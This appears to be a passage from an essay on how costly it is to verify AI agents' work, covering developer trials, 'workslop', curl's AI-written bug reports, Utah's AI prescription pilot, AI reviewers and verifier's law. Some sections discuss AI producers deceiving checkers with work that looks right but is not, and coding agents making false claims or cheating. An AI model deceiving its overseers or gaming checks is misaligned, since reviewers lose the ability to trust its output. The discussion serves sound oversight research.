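These developers checked the AI's work. Three quarters said they read every line of code it wrote, and all said they had to modify it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they often reviewed and tested code they then threw away. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting all the changes and solving it by hand. Becker and colleagues found no obvious difference in quality between code submitted with and without AI. Human review can therefore work well when reviewers know the project and put their own names on the result, but here it took a lot of time.

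It is less clear how much of the slowdown came from checking. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of 44 tasks and found that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still take 108, so reviewing can't explain the whole slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. But the 9% understates total checking, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately.

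Becker and colleagues randomised access to AI, and the developers decided how much to check. The trial therefore didn't test the effect of adding a verification step, although Feigh writes that completion times rose "when a verification step was included".

### What has changed since 2025

The 19% slowdown is out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

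| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than these figures. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work in which AI helps most. METR also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially,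 but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, incorrectly states that the update left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged. The estimate went from a slowdown to a speed-up.

Some estimates are now far higher. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. The models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, one of which is that each line of code is as good as it used to be. Nobody can know that without checking the code.

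*Vibe Coding* also cites data on 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI. By May 2026 the developers' individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, and incidents can grow quickly from a low base and still be rare. Still, the data suggest that some of the time a developer saves is offset by extra work for colleagues. A trial that times only the person using AI would miss most of that extra work.

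### The verification burden

Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate, and links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses the same term for the labour of managing verification, and predicts that the burden will be lighter in software, where automated tests do much of the checking, than in fields such as healthcare.

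Older research on attention and automation helps explain why checking is such a heavy burden. A writer generally knows when a draft is good enough, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking. Readers are also more likely to believe text that is easy to read, and agents write very readable text. When automation usually performs well, people who check it mostly find nothing, so checking feels unproductive and they become less vigilant.

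Rare errors are also harder to notice. Feigh compares reviewers to airport security screeners, who miss unusual threats more often than common ones. A reviewer who found errors in a third of reports last year may look less closely when this year's agent makes errors in only one report in 50. The detection rate measured last year may then overstate the share of errors the reviewer catches now.

Feigh cites real productivity gains in office work and doesn't claim that checking always cancels out such gains. According to Feigh, existing studies don't establish a universal verification "tax".

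### Work passed on to colleagues

The person who has to check an agent's output is often not the person who asked for it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports on "workslop", a new word for AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined it after surveying 1,150 full-time US desk workers, according to BetterUp.

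Nearly 40% of the workers said they had received workslop in the past month. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* reports that they spent nearly two hours on each instance, about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. The 20-minute figure is more useful because, by their own estimate, the workers would have spent about five sixths of those two hours on the task anyway.

The magazine also puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, and at over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to about $22 million a year.

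The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* points out that all of these numbers depend on people's memory of how they spent their time. METR's developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so an office worker's estimate of 20 extra minutes deserves little trust. BetterUp also sells training that it presents as a solution. The survey is decent evidence that many people receive work they find poor, but it doesn't reliably measure how much time they lose to it.

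In the survey reported in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work downstream to whoever received it. One complained about a colleague who sent unverified drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another hated receiving documents labelled as AI-generated with a request to verify them, because the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME".

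The second complaint applies directly to fail-loud design. A "verify this document" label appears whether or not there is an error and doesn't identify a particular one, even though it looks like a warning. The sender may feel that the label has dealt with the problem, while a busy recipient ignores it. The document then reaches the next person with both names attached, although neither the sender nor the recipient has checked it.

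### Who gains, and why

Some people who review AI output clearly benefit. The stronger business owners in the Kenyan trial may have gained from the same kind of advice that hurt the weaker ones. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of a university course, proposes an explanation for such differences. It defines "judgement burden" as the expertise a learner needs to separate accurate, usable AI output from the rest. This takes subject knowledge, time and confidence, which weaker students have least of, so AI should help stronger students most when students have to do their own checking. In the course, an expert verified the AI-generated study materials first so that students didn't have to.

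Wanting to check AI output doesn't make people able to judge it. In a survey of university students reported in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer said they had become better at judging its accuracy. The answers are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how often they do what they know they should.

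Expertise doesn't guarantee a gain either. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They could judge the AI's code well, but they could also have written it quickly themselves. AI helped more with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used a feature called Git hooks estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

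People with a low checking ratio therefore gain the most, such as a developer who would need hours to learn how to set up a Git hook but can see fairly quickly whether it runs when it should. A beginner who cannot write the code or tell whether it is safe may feel they gain even more, because they skip the check without realizing it.

### A review step that exists on paper

A workflow designer can easily write "a manager approves the report" and assume that the manager will catch nearly every error. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time. If the manager catches 95% of the errors, the formula given earlier gives a silent-error share of about 0.5%. If the manager has 30 reports to approve in one morning and catches 20% of the errors, the share is 8.2%, compared with 10% with no review at all. The workflow's records look much the same at either catch rate, because each accepted report carries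 a signature.

The records give some evidence of how carefully people check. If a proper check takes two hours and managers approve reports within five minutes of opening them, they aren't doing a proper check. The rejection rate also helps, given an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject only 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, and fewer if some of the rejections are mistaken.

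Feigh cites the engineer David Woods, who described in 1985 how automation takes over practical authority for a task while a person keeps the responsibility. If a company holds a manager responsible for 30 reports but allows time to check only three, the share of errors caught depends mostly on the company's schedule rather than on the manager. Feigh argues that workers who remain accountable for AI-assisted output need the time, training and authority to verify it.

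Approving without checking can also be the right decision. Fok and Weld describe an AI that is right 99.999% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should accept the AI's answer, and that decision is still right even if the answer turns out to be wrong. But approval without checking adds no protection, so the designer should assume a detection rate of zero and ask whether the agent's error rate is low enough for the stakes.

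## Can hard-to-check work be made easier to check?

In the maze experiments, people caught more of the AI's errors when a highlighted route shortened a long check. Employers can try to shorten checks of real work by preparing them in advance, asking the agent for evidence, splitting the task, reviewing only a sample or giving the review to another AI model. These methods help a lot with repetitive work and least with strategic advice.

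### Preparing the check in advance

Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem in seconds. Reading a program for mistakes is tedious, but good test cases make it quick to check any number of submitted programs.

Preparing a check takes time, so it saves time overall only if the task comes up often enough. Let F be the time to prepare the check, R the time to check one output without preparation, and r the time with it. Preparation then saves R − r per output, and the total time saved equals the preparation time after F/(R − r) outputs.

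Suppose an agent writes a weekly sales report for a chain of shops. The report takes four hours to write by hand and two hours to check, a check-to-write ratio of 0.5. An analyst spends 30 hours writing acceptance criteria and a program that tests most of them, which cuts the check to 15 minutes. This saves 1.75 hours per report, so it takes about 17 reports, or four months, to make up for the 30 hours.

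| Reports checked | Average time per report, with preparation | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | 7.6 |
| 12 | 2 hours 45 minutes | 0.69 |
| 52 | 50 minutes | 0.21 |
| 260 | 22 minutes | 0.09 |

If the report changes every quarter and the analyst needs five hours each time to update the program, the ratio after a year is 0.30 instead of 0.21.

Preparation can also include limiting what the agent may deliver. Many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to be sure that it's harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler notation for links and bold text and generate the HTML themselves. An employer can similarly require every figure in a report to come from a fixed set of databases, so the checker has fewer places to look.

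Writing the criteria before reading the result helps even when a task comes up only once. Someone commissioning a market study can list the competitors it must cover and the evidence that would change the decision. This takes judgement, but good writing in the study can't influence a list made beforehand. In the BCG experiment, good writing raised the scores of wrong recommendations.

Preparation only partly helps with checking some tasks, such as Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it. Research questions have the same problem, because a good report may contain a point that nobody thought to list. Any error in a prepared check also recurs every time the check runs. For example, each broken task in the benchmark that OpenAI audited could give a wrong result for every model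 that attempted it.

### Asking for a certificate

The agent can also deliver evidence that makes its answer quick to check. Computer scientists know how to do this for many standard problems. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes algorithms that output a certificate with every answer. A small separate program takes the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it.

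One of their examples amounts to a seating problem. A host has two tables and wants to keep every pair of feuding guests apart. An ordinary program outputs only "possible" or "impossible", so the host has to trust it. A certifying program supports "possible" with a seating plan, and "impossible" with a ring of an odd number of guests, each feuding with the next. If Ann is feuding with Ben, Ben with Cal, and Cal with Ann, then putting Ann at the first table forces Ben to the second and Cal back to the first, with Ann. The same thing happens in any odd ring.

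The program works as follows:

1. It seats one guest at the first table.
2. It seats everyone who is feuding with that guest at the other table and notes who forced each move. It does the same for each newly seated guest, and starts again with an unseated guest if it runs out.
3. Once everyone has a seat, it looks at every feuding pair. If no pair shares a table, it outputs the plan.
4. If a pair does share a table, it follows the notes back from both guests until the two trails meet. The trails, joined by the pair's own feud, form the ring.

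Every step along a trail switches tables, so two guests at the same table are either both an even number of steps from the meeting point or both an odd number. Their two trails therefore contain an even number of feuds in total, and adding the feud between the two guests makes the total odd.

The host doesn't need to know how the program found the ring, or even that such a ring always exists when the seating is impossible. A wrong answer can't come with a valid certificate, so the checker rejects it immediately. This fail-loud design protects the host from bugs that the programmer doesn't know about.

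McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that anyone with a formal proof that a program is correct can make the program certifying, in a weak sense, without slowing it down much. But few programs have such a proof, and the construction is artificial. For many problems, nobody has found a natural certificate, and McConnell and colleagues describe finding one as an art.

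The producer often already has the certificate and only needs to keep it and pass it on. For example, multiplying the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633 takes seconds. Someone given only 8,633 has to find its factors to confirm that it is the product of two primes. Nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number with a thousand digits, but if the sender includes the two primes, the check is easy even at that length.

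A research agent is in much the same position as the sender, because it had the supporting passage when it wrote the claim. If the agent has to quote that passage, a program can confirm that the source exists and contains the quotation, and a person only has to read the quotation beside the claim. In the earlier example of a report with 60 claims, the program would save the hour spent confirming that sources exist. Quotations would save another four hours if reading each one takes one minute instead of the five needed to find the passage and compare it with the claim. The total would fall from 14 hours to nine, and the checking ratio from 0.88 to 0.56. More than half of the remaining time is the five-hour search for omitted evidence, for which the agent can't provide a certificate. A quotation can also mislead if the next paragraph in the source contradicts it.

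### Bug reports at curl

The free software project curl has received reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, first without certificates and then with them. curl transfers data over networks, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. The project began paying rewards for vulnerability reports in 2019, and Stenberg recounts in *The pressure* and earlier posts that it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were, as people submitted invented reports written by AI.

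These reports were easy to write but sometimes took a long time to debunk. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) include one report that names a function that doesn't exist and describes a crash that never happened, with made-up debugging output. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards removed a reason to submit junk. Better models probably helped too, since almost every report still involved AI. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October, reports often came with a good reproducer, an input or script that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be a complicated part of the job, but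 now takes "a prompt or two".

A reproducer lets a reviewer check that a program misbehaves, but it doesn't establish that the misbehaviour is dangerous, as a batch of reports in November showed. Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects for vulnerabilities sent curl 45 findings at once, with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts.

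| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

By this count, 91% of the findings were real problems but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure. The patch recommended in the completely wrong finding would have introduced the flaw that the finding reported.

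Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability still takes up most of the time. In 2025 the assessment took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven people on the security team, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). In the slides from October 2026, it still takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. This is probably because the team can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function once someone has looked for the function, but for a real bug they have to decide who could exploit it and how.

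curl was still receiving about ten reports a day during one stretch in October, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24 (2026). At four hours each, near the low end, that is 40 hours of work a day. From October 26 the project began asking people to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

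Stenberg's slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to review. A certificate would reduce the review cost only to the extent that it proved what the reviewer needed to know.

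### Splitting the work

Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until someone can check each piece. This makes each check simpler, and errors take less time to fix. Suppose a report has ten sections, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, so the whole report is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that checking takes 27% as long as writing, as in OpenAI's study of office work. If an expert rewrites the whole report whenever a check finds an error, the expected time is 0.27 + 0.40, or 67% of the time the work takes by hand, a 1.5x speed-up. If the expert rewrites only the faulty sections, it is 0.27 + 0.05, or 32%, a 3.1x speed-up.

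Checking a report one section at a time assumes that correct sections make a correct report, which is often false. Suppose one agent finds that 40% of a town's 10,000 households will buy furniture this year, and a second finds that 50% of households shop online. Both figures are right. A third agent correctly multiplies them and reports that 2,000 households do both. But this method is valid only if furniture buyers are as likely as other households to shop online. If none of them shop online, the true number is zero, and if they all do, it is 4,000. A checker who examines each agent's work separately will find nothing wrong, because the assumption isn't stated in any of it.

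Pieces of a task can also meet their own requirements in ways that don't fit together. For example, a medical test must not miss sick people or alarm healthy ones. An agent responsible only for the first requirement can meet it by declaring everyone sick, and one responsible only for the second can meet it by declaring everyone healthy. Both agents pass their checks, but their work can't be combined into a useful test.

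Someone therefore has to check how the pieces fit together, which gets harder as the number of pieces grows. Ten pieces form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 20 pieces form 190. Some conflicts involve more than two pieces. Engineers keep this manageable by limiting how one piece can affect another, for example by allowing two programs to exchange data only in a fixed format. An analyst can similarly require each section of a report to list the assumptions it takes from the others. That would probably expose the mistake about furniture buyers, if the agent recognised that it was making an assumption.

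### Full review first, then samples

When an agent does the same kind of task many times, an employer can check everything at first and less later. Utah is trying this with acne prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system asks patients about their health, analyses photographs of their faces and prescribes treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three stages:

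1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser describes the second stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would make about 600 in all.)

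The saving is large if the pilot grows. With 10,000 patients, doctors would review about 1,450 cases, not counting the extra reviews for side effects. A simple calculation shows how much the early cases can establish. Suppose the AI makes a certain kind of error at rate q, independently in each case. The chance of seeing no such error in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

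(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Cases with no errors | Error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
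| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 500 patients with no serious adverse event, the rate could therefore still be nearly 0.6%, or about one patient in 170, which would be far too high for an acne treatment. The main reason to expect a much lower rate is that doctors have prescribed these treatments for decades, and the AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. The pilot's record adds little evidence about rare harms. It is more useful for detecting common mistakes, such as prescribing for a rash that isn't acne.

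The requirement for agreement with doctors is looser. If doctors disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI passes with exactly 95% agreement, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements would be matters of taste, since doctors also disagree with one another.

The rule of three also works only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the limit after finding no errors in 500 cases is 3/(500 × 0.7), or nearly 0.9%. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of good prescriptions in a row may notice even fewer.

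The limit applies to future cases only if they resemble past ones. A new version of the AI model may make different mistakes, so the count should arguably start again after every update. The patients can change too. The pilot is for adults, and the company's medical adviser hopes to extend it to patients as young as 13. A clean record with adults would be weak evidence that the model makes few mistakes with children.

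Sampling can detect such changes, but slowly. Suppose the service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update causes errors in 1% of them. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten errors in the first month, and a 96% chance of including at least one error within three months. Sampling measures the agent's error rate, but about nine out of ten patients with a wrong prescription get no review unless something visibly goes wrong.

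Utah's terms partly make up for this. The state's agreement with the company, published by the Utah Department of Commerce as *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm that its AI's outputs cause. It also makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the technology. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's plan also moves to reviewing a 10% sample. Members of the board helped design the acne pilot, though.

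Gradually tapering review suits prescriptions because doctors can judge each one fairly quickly. Reviewing 500 research reports at 14 hours each would take one person about four years, and the agent would be out of date by then. Nobody could do the first 500 reviews for strategic advice.

### AI reviewers

If a check needs judgement, an employer can have another AI model do it. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for OpenAI's benchmark of office work. It compared pairs of files and agreed with human experts on which was better 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader therefore predicted an expert's preference nearly as well as a second expert did, but neither was very reliable, since guessing would be right about half the time.

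More recent reviewers do much better when they have something specific to look for. In the studies described earlier, GPT-6 Astra caught most of the false claims in coding agents' reports when it had a guide, and Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. Current models are weaker at judging how much a problem matters. In the curl findings, Anthropic's scanner usually identified real problems but usually misjudged their severity.

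An AI reviewer is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model that did the work. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of its outputs, and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses misses 20% of those errors. Then 2% of all outputs are wrong and get through. Now suppose half of the agent's errors come from false information that both models learned, so the reviewer misses all of those errors and 20% of the rest. Then 6% of all outputs are wrong and get through, three times as many as before.

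Adding reviewers doesn't fix this. When reviewers have unrelated weaknesses, a second one cuts the share of wrong outputs that get through from 2% to 0.4%. With the shared belief, the share only falls from 6% to 5.2%, and even a hundred more reviewers couldn't bring it below 5%. Unanimous approval of a report by a panel of models may therefore add very little evidence, even if it looks strong.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which compared 37 models, found that models were better at improving the answers of other model families than their own. An employer should therefore prefer a reviewer from a different developer. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since different developers train their models on much of the same text. At curl, several people running similar tools often report the same flaw, so the tools evidently find some of the same flaws. They may also miss some of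 the same flaws, but duplicate reports can't show that.

### Wentworth and Christiano on finding flaws

How far AI reviewers can help depends partly on an older dispute between two AI alignment researchers over whether checking work is generally easier than doing it. John Wentworth argues that people who think it is are generalizing from a biased sample. Their standard examples come from NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving in those cases.

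Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, because a program that prints a word and ends is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Paul Christiano replies that most people's intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. If someone asks for a program that stops and can't understand the one they get, they can ask for a simpler one. The checker only needs to recognise clear successes, so it doesn't matter that no method can determine whether every program stops.

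Wentworth answers that this is less reassuring when the producer may be trying to deceive the checker, because such a producer would look for work that seems clearly right but isn't. He argues that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano points out that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

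Christiano's main reply is that a second AI can help the person checking by searching the first AI's work for flaws and pointing them out, since a reported security hole is usually easy to confirm. If the person can't follow the explanation, the second AI can demonstrate the flaw by attacking the program. Christiano also looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

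Wentworth doubts that this lack of counterexamples means much, since people would mostly fail to notice a flaw that is too hard to recognise. Wentworth adds that juries are notoriously unreliable even though each side has a lawyer to point out the other's mistakes. Christiano suggests looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, because these should be common if very hard cases are.

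The curl reports are an intermediate case. Reproducers made it easy to confirm that something was wrong, as Christiano expected, but experienced maintainers still needed hours or days to decide whether the problem was a security hole. Outside software, there is often no test to run. If an AI reviewer objects that fewer than 47% of the furniture maker's sales will move online, the objection is as hard to check as the original advice. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for work that is already fairly easy to test.

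Another objection is that flaws may remain even when a reviewer finds no more. By late May 2026, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, though Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one low-severity problem in its first scan of the project shortly before.

A clean review is more reassuring when the reviewer has a higher detection rate. Suppose half of all programs of some kind contain a serious hole. A program that passes review has a 9% chance of containing one if the reviewer would find it 90% of the time, and a 41% chance if the reviewer would find it only 30% of the time.

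An employer can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 18 of 20, the rate is around 90% for errors like those. Errors that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.

Two reviewers working separately give another estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which makes 30 in total. Together the reviewers have found 25, leaving about five. This works only if the reviewers' weaknesses are unrelated. If there are 30 flaws but the reviewers are similar models and 14 flaws are on both lists, the same calculation gives a total of about 21. The reviewers have found 21 together, so there appear to be no flaws left to find when nine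 remain.

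## Does the limit recede as agents improve?

People disagree about how the rapid improvement of agents will affect the effort of checking their work. Some expect agents to improve faster on work that is easy to check, because developers can train them on it. Others expect agents to produce so much that people's capacity to check it becomes the main limit on the agents' usefulness. A more hopeful view is that agents will become reliable enough to need little checking.

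### Training on what can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Without a way to score the attempts, the method doesn't work. Jason Wei concludes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task suits training if it meets five conditions:

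1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, as well as to sort them into right and wrong.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly check whether a proposed arrangement fits, and rank those that do by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve tackles problems like this by guessing, checking and building on the best guesses. The furniture maker's decision about its shops, by contrast, fails at least the first four conditions. Experts disagree about what good advice is, the result takes years to arrive, the company can try only one answer, and luck affects the outcome.

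Recent mathematics fits Wei's prediction well, since models have now proved famous theorems in a form that a proof checker can confirm. Wei's own evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. This evidence is weaker, because Wei also says a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it didn't meet the first four conditions. If researchers mostly test AI on checkable work, they will mostly see progress there.

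The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*. Traditional software automates what people can specify, so someone predicting the effect of computers in the 1980s would have looked for jobs with explicit rules, such as typing and bookkeeping. AI automates what people can verify, so someone making the same prediction now would look for jobs a model can practise. Karpathy thinks practice requires an environment where the model can make many attempts, start fresh each time, and get an automatic score for each one.

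Wei's list omits the ability to start again, which many business decisions lack. The furniture maker can't reopen its 12 shops and try something else. Karpathy says AI has to learn tasks like this by weaker methods such as imitation, unless skills happen to carry over from other training. Karpathy therefore expects mathematics and code to advance rapidly while creative and strategic work lags. Karpathy's list of fast-moving tasks also includes maximising the time people spend watching videos. This example shows a weakness of optimising whatever is easy to measure, because people don't necessarily think better of the videos they watch for longest.

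### Checkable in training, checkable in use

Both arguments concern what a developer can check while training a model. An employer has to check the agent's answer to a new question, which can be much harder.

Developers can train models on questions whose answers they already know. To teach a model forecasting, for example, a developer can ask it about last year's events, hide the outcomes and score its answers immediately. This training might make the model's forecasts much better, but a client who asks about next year would still have to wait a year to check the answer.

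A task can also be easy to check but hard to train on. Suppose an agent repairs the control software of an old factory. The staff can see within a minute whether the conveyor belt moves, so the repair is easy to check, at least in that respect. But no developer can let a model make 10,000 attempts on a working factory, so the task may be hard to train on unless someone builds a good simulation.

Training also tolerates a much less accurate check. Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict one time in five, at random. Right answers pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so over thousands of attempts the training still favours right answers. An employer who relies on the same check will accept a fifth of the wrong reports and reject a fifth of the right ones. (Training is less forgiving of errors that aren't random, because a model can learn to exploit them.)

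Even if verifier's law is true, it mainly predicts how often an agent will be right and doesn't predict how long an employer will need to check a particular answer.

### When checking becomes the main constraint

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 paper by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models the spread of AI agents using two costs. The cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result can't fall in the same way, because it depends on human time and experience. In the model, the "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify keeps widening.

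Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of expert time a month for checking reports, and each report takes ten hours to check. If its agents produce 100 reports a month, it can check them all. If their output doubles every six months, they produce 400 reports a month after a year, and the company can check a quarter of them. After two years they produce 1,600, and it can check 6%. To check them all, it would have to cut the time per report from ten hours to less than 40 minutes. Producing reports more cheaply doesn't reduce the time needed to check them, just as a faster model can't raise the limit that review time puts on an expert's speed-up.

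Catalini and colleagues use the two costs to divide work into four zones. The table adds an example of each.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Code with a thorough test suite |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A long survey of a scientific literature |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Settling a quarrel between business partners |

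They expect competition to push companies into the runaway-risk zone. A company that uses unchecked work saves money immediately, while much of the damage from errors falls on other people or comes later. They also point out that the first popular AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that people could check in seconds. This fits the theory, though such products may also have been the easiest to build.

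The model is theoretical and doesn't measure either curve. Its most doubtful assumption is that verification stays tied to human time. Lean checked 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without anyone reading them, and Freivalds' method checks a matrix product faster than any computer can multiply the matrices. The assumption is much more plausible for work that a person has to judge, such as a literature survey or a business plan. Catalini and colleagues don't regard the outcome as inevitable. They recommend investing in better tools for observing agents, in training people, and in rules that make companies liable for the harm their agents cause.

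Jake Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, reaches a similar view without a model. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) writes that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check AI systems isn't. Taylor calls this gap "verification asymmetry", but uses the term for testing whole systems for safety rather than checking one piece of work. Taylor proposes public, standardised testing tools, which would help buyers compare agents but wouldn't show whether a particular report from an agent is right.

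### Agents reliable enough to leave alone

An agent that was right nearly every time could go mostly unchecked, much as hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums by hand. If an employer can tolerate errors in 1% of accepted outputs, an agent that is right 99% of the time needs no routine checking.

The difficulty is establishing that the agent is reliable enough. By the rule of three, the employer needs about 300 outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. An automatic check might take an afternoon, but one person checking 300 research reports at 14 hours each would need about two years. The employer has to do this checking only once per model, however many reports follow.

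Another problem with hard-to-score work is that the people judging it make mistakes. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions, and that a second process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

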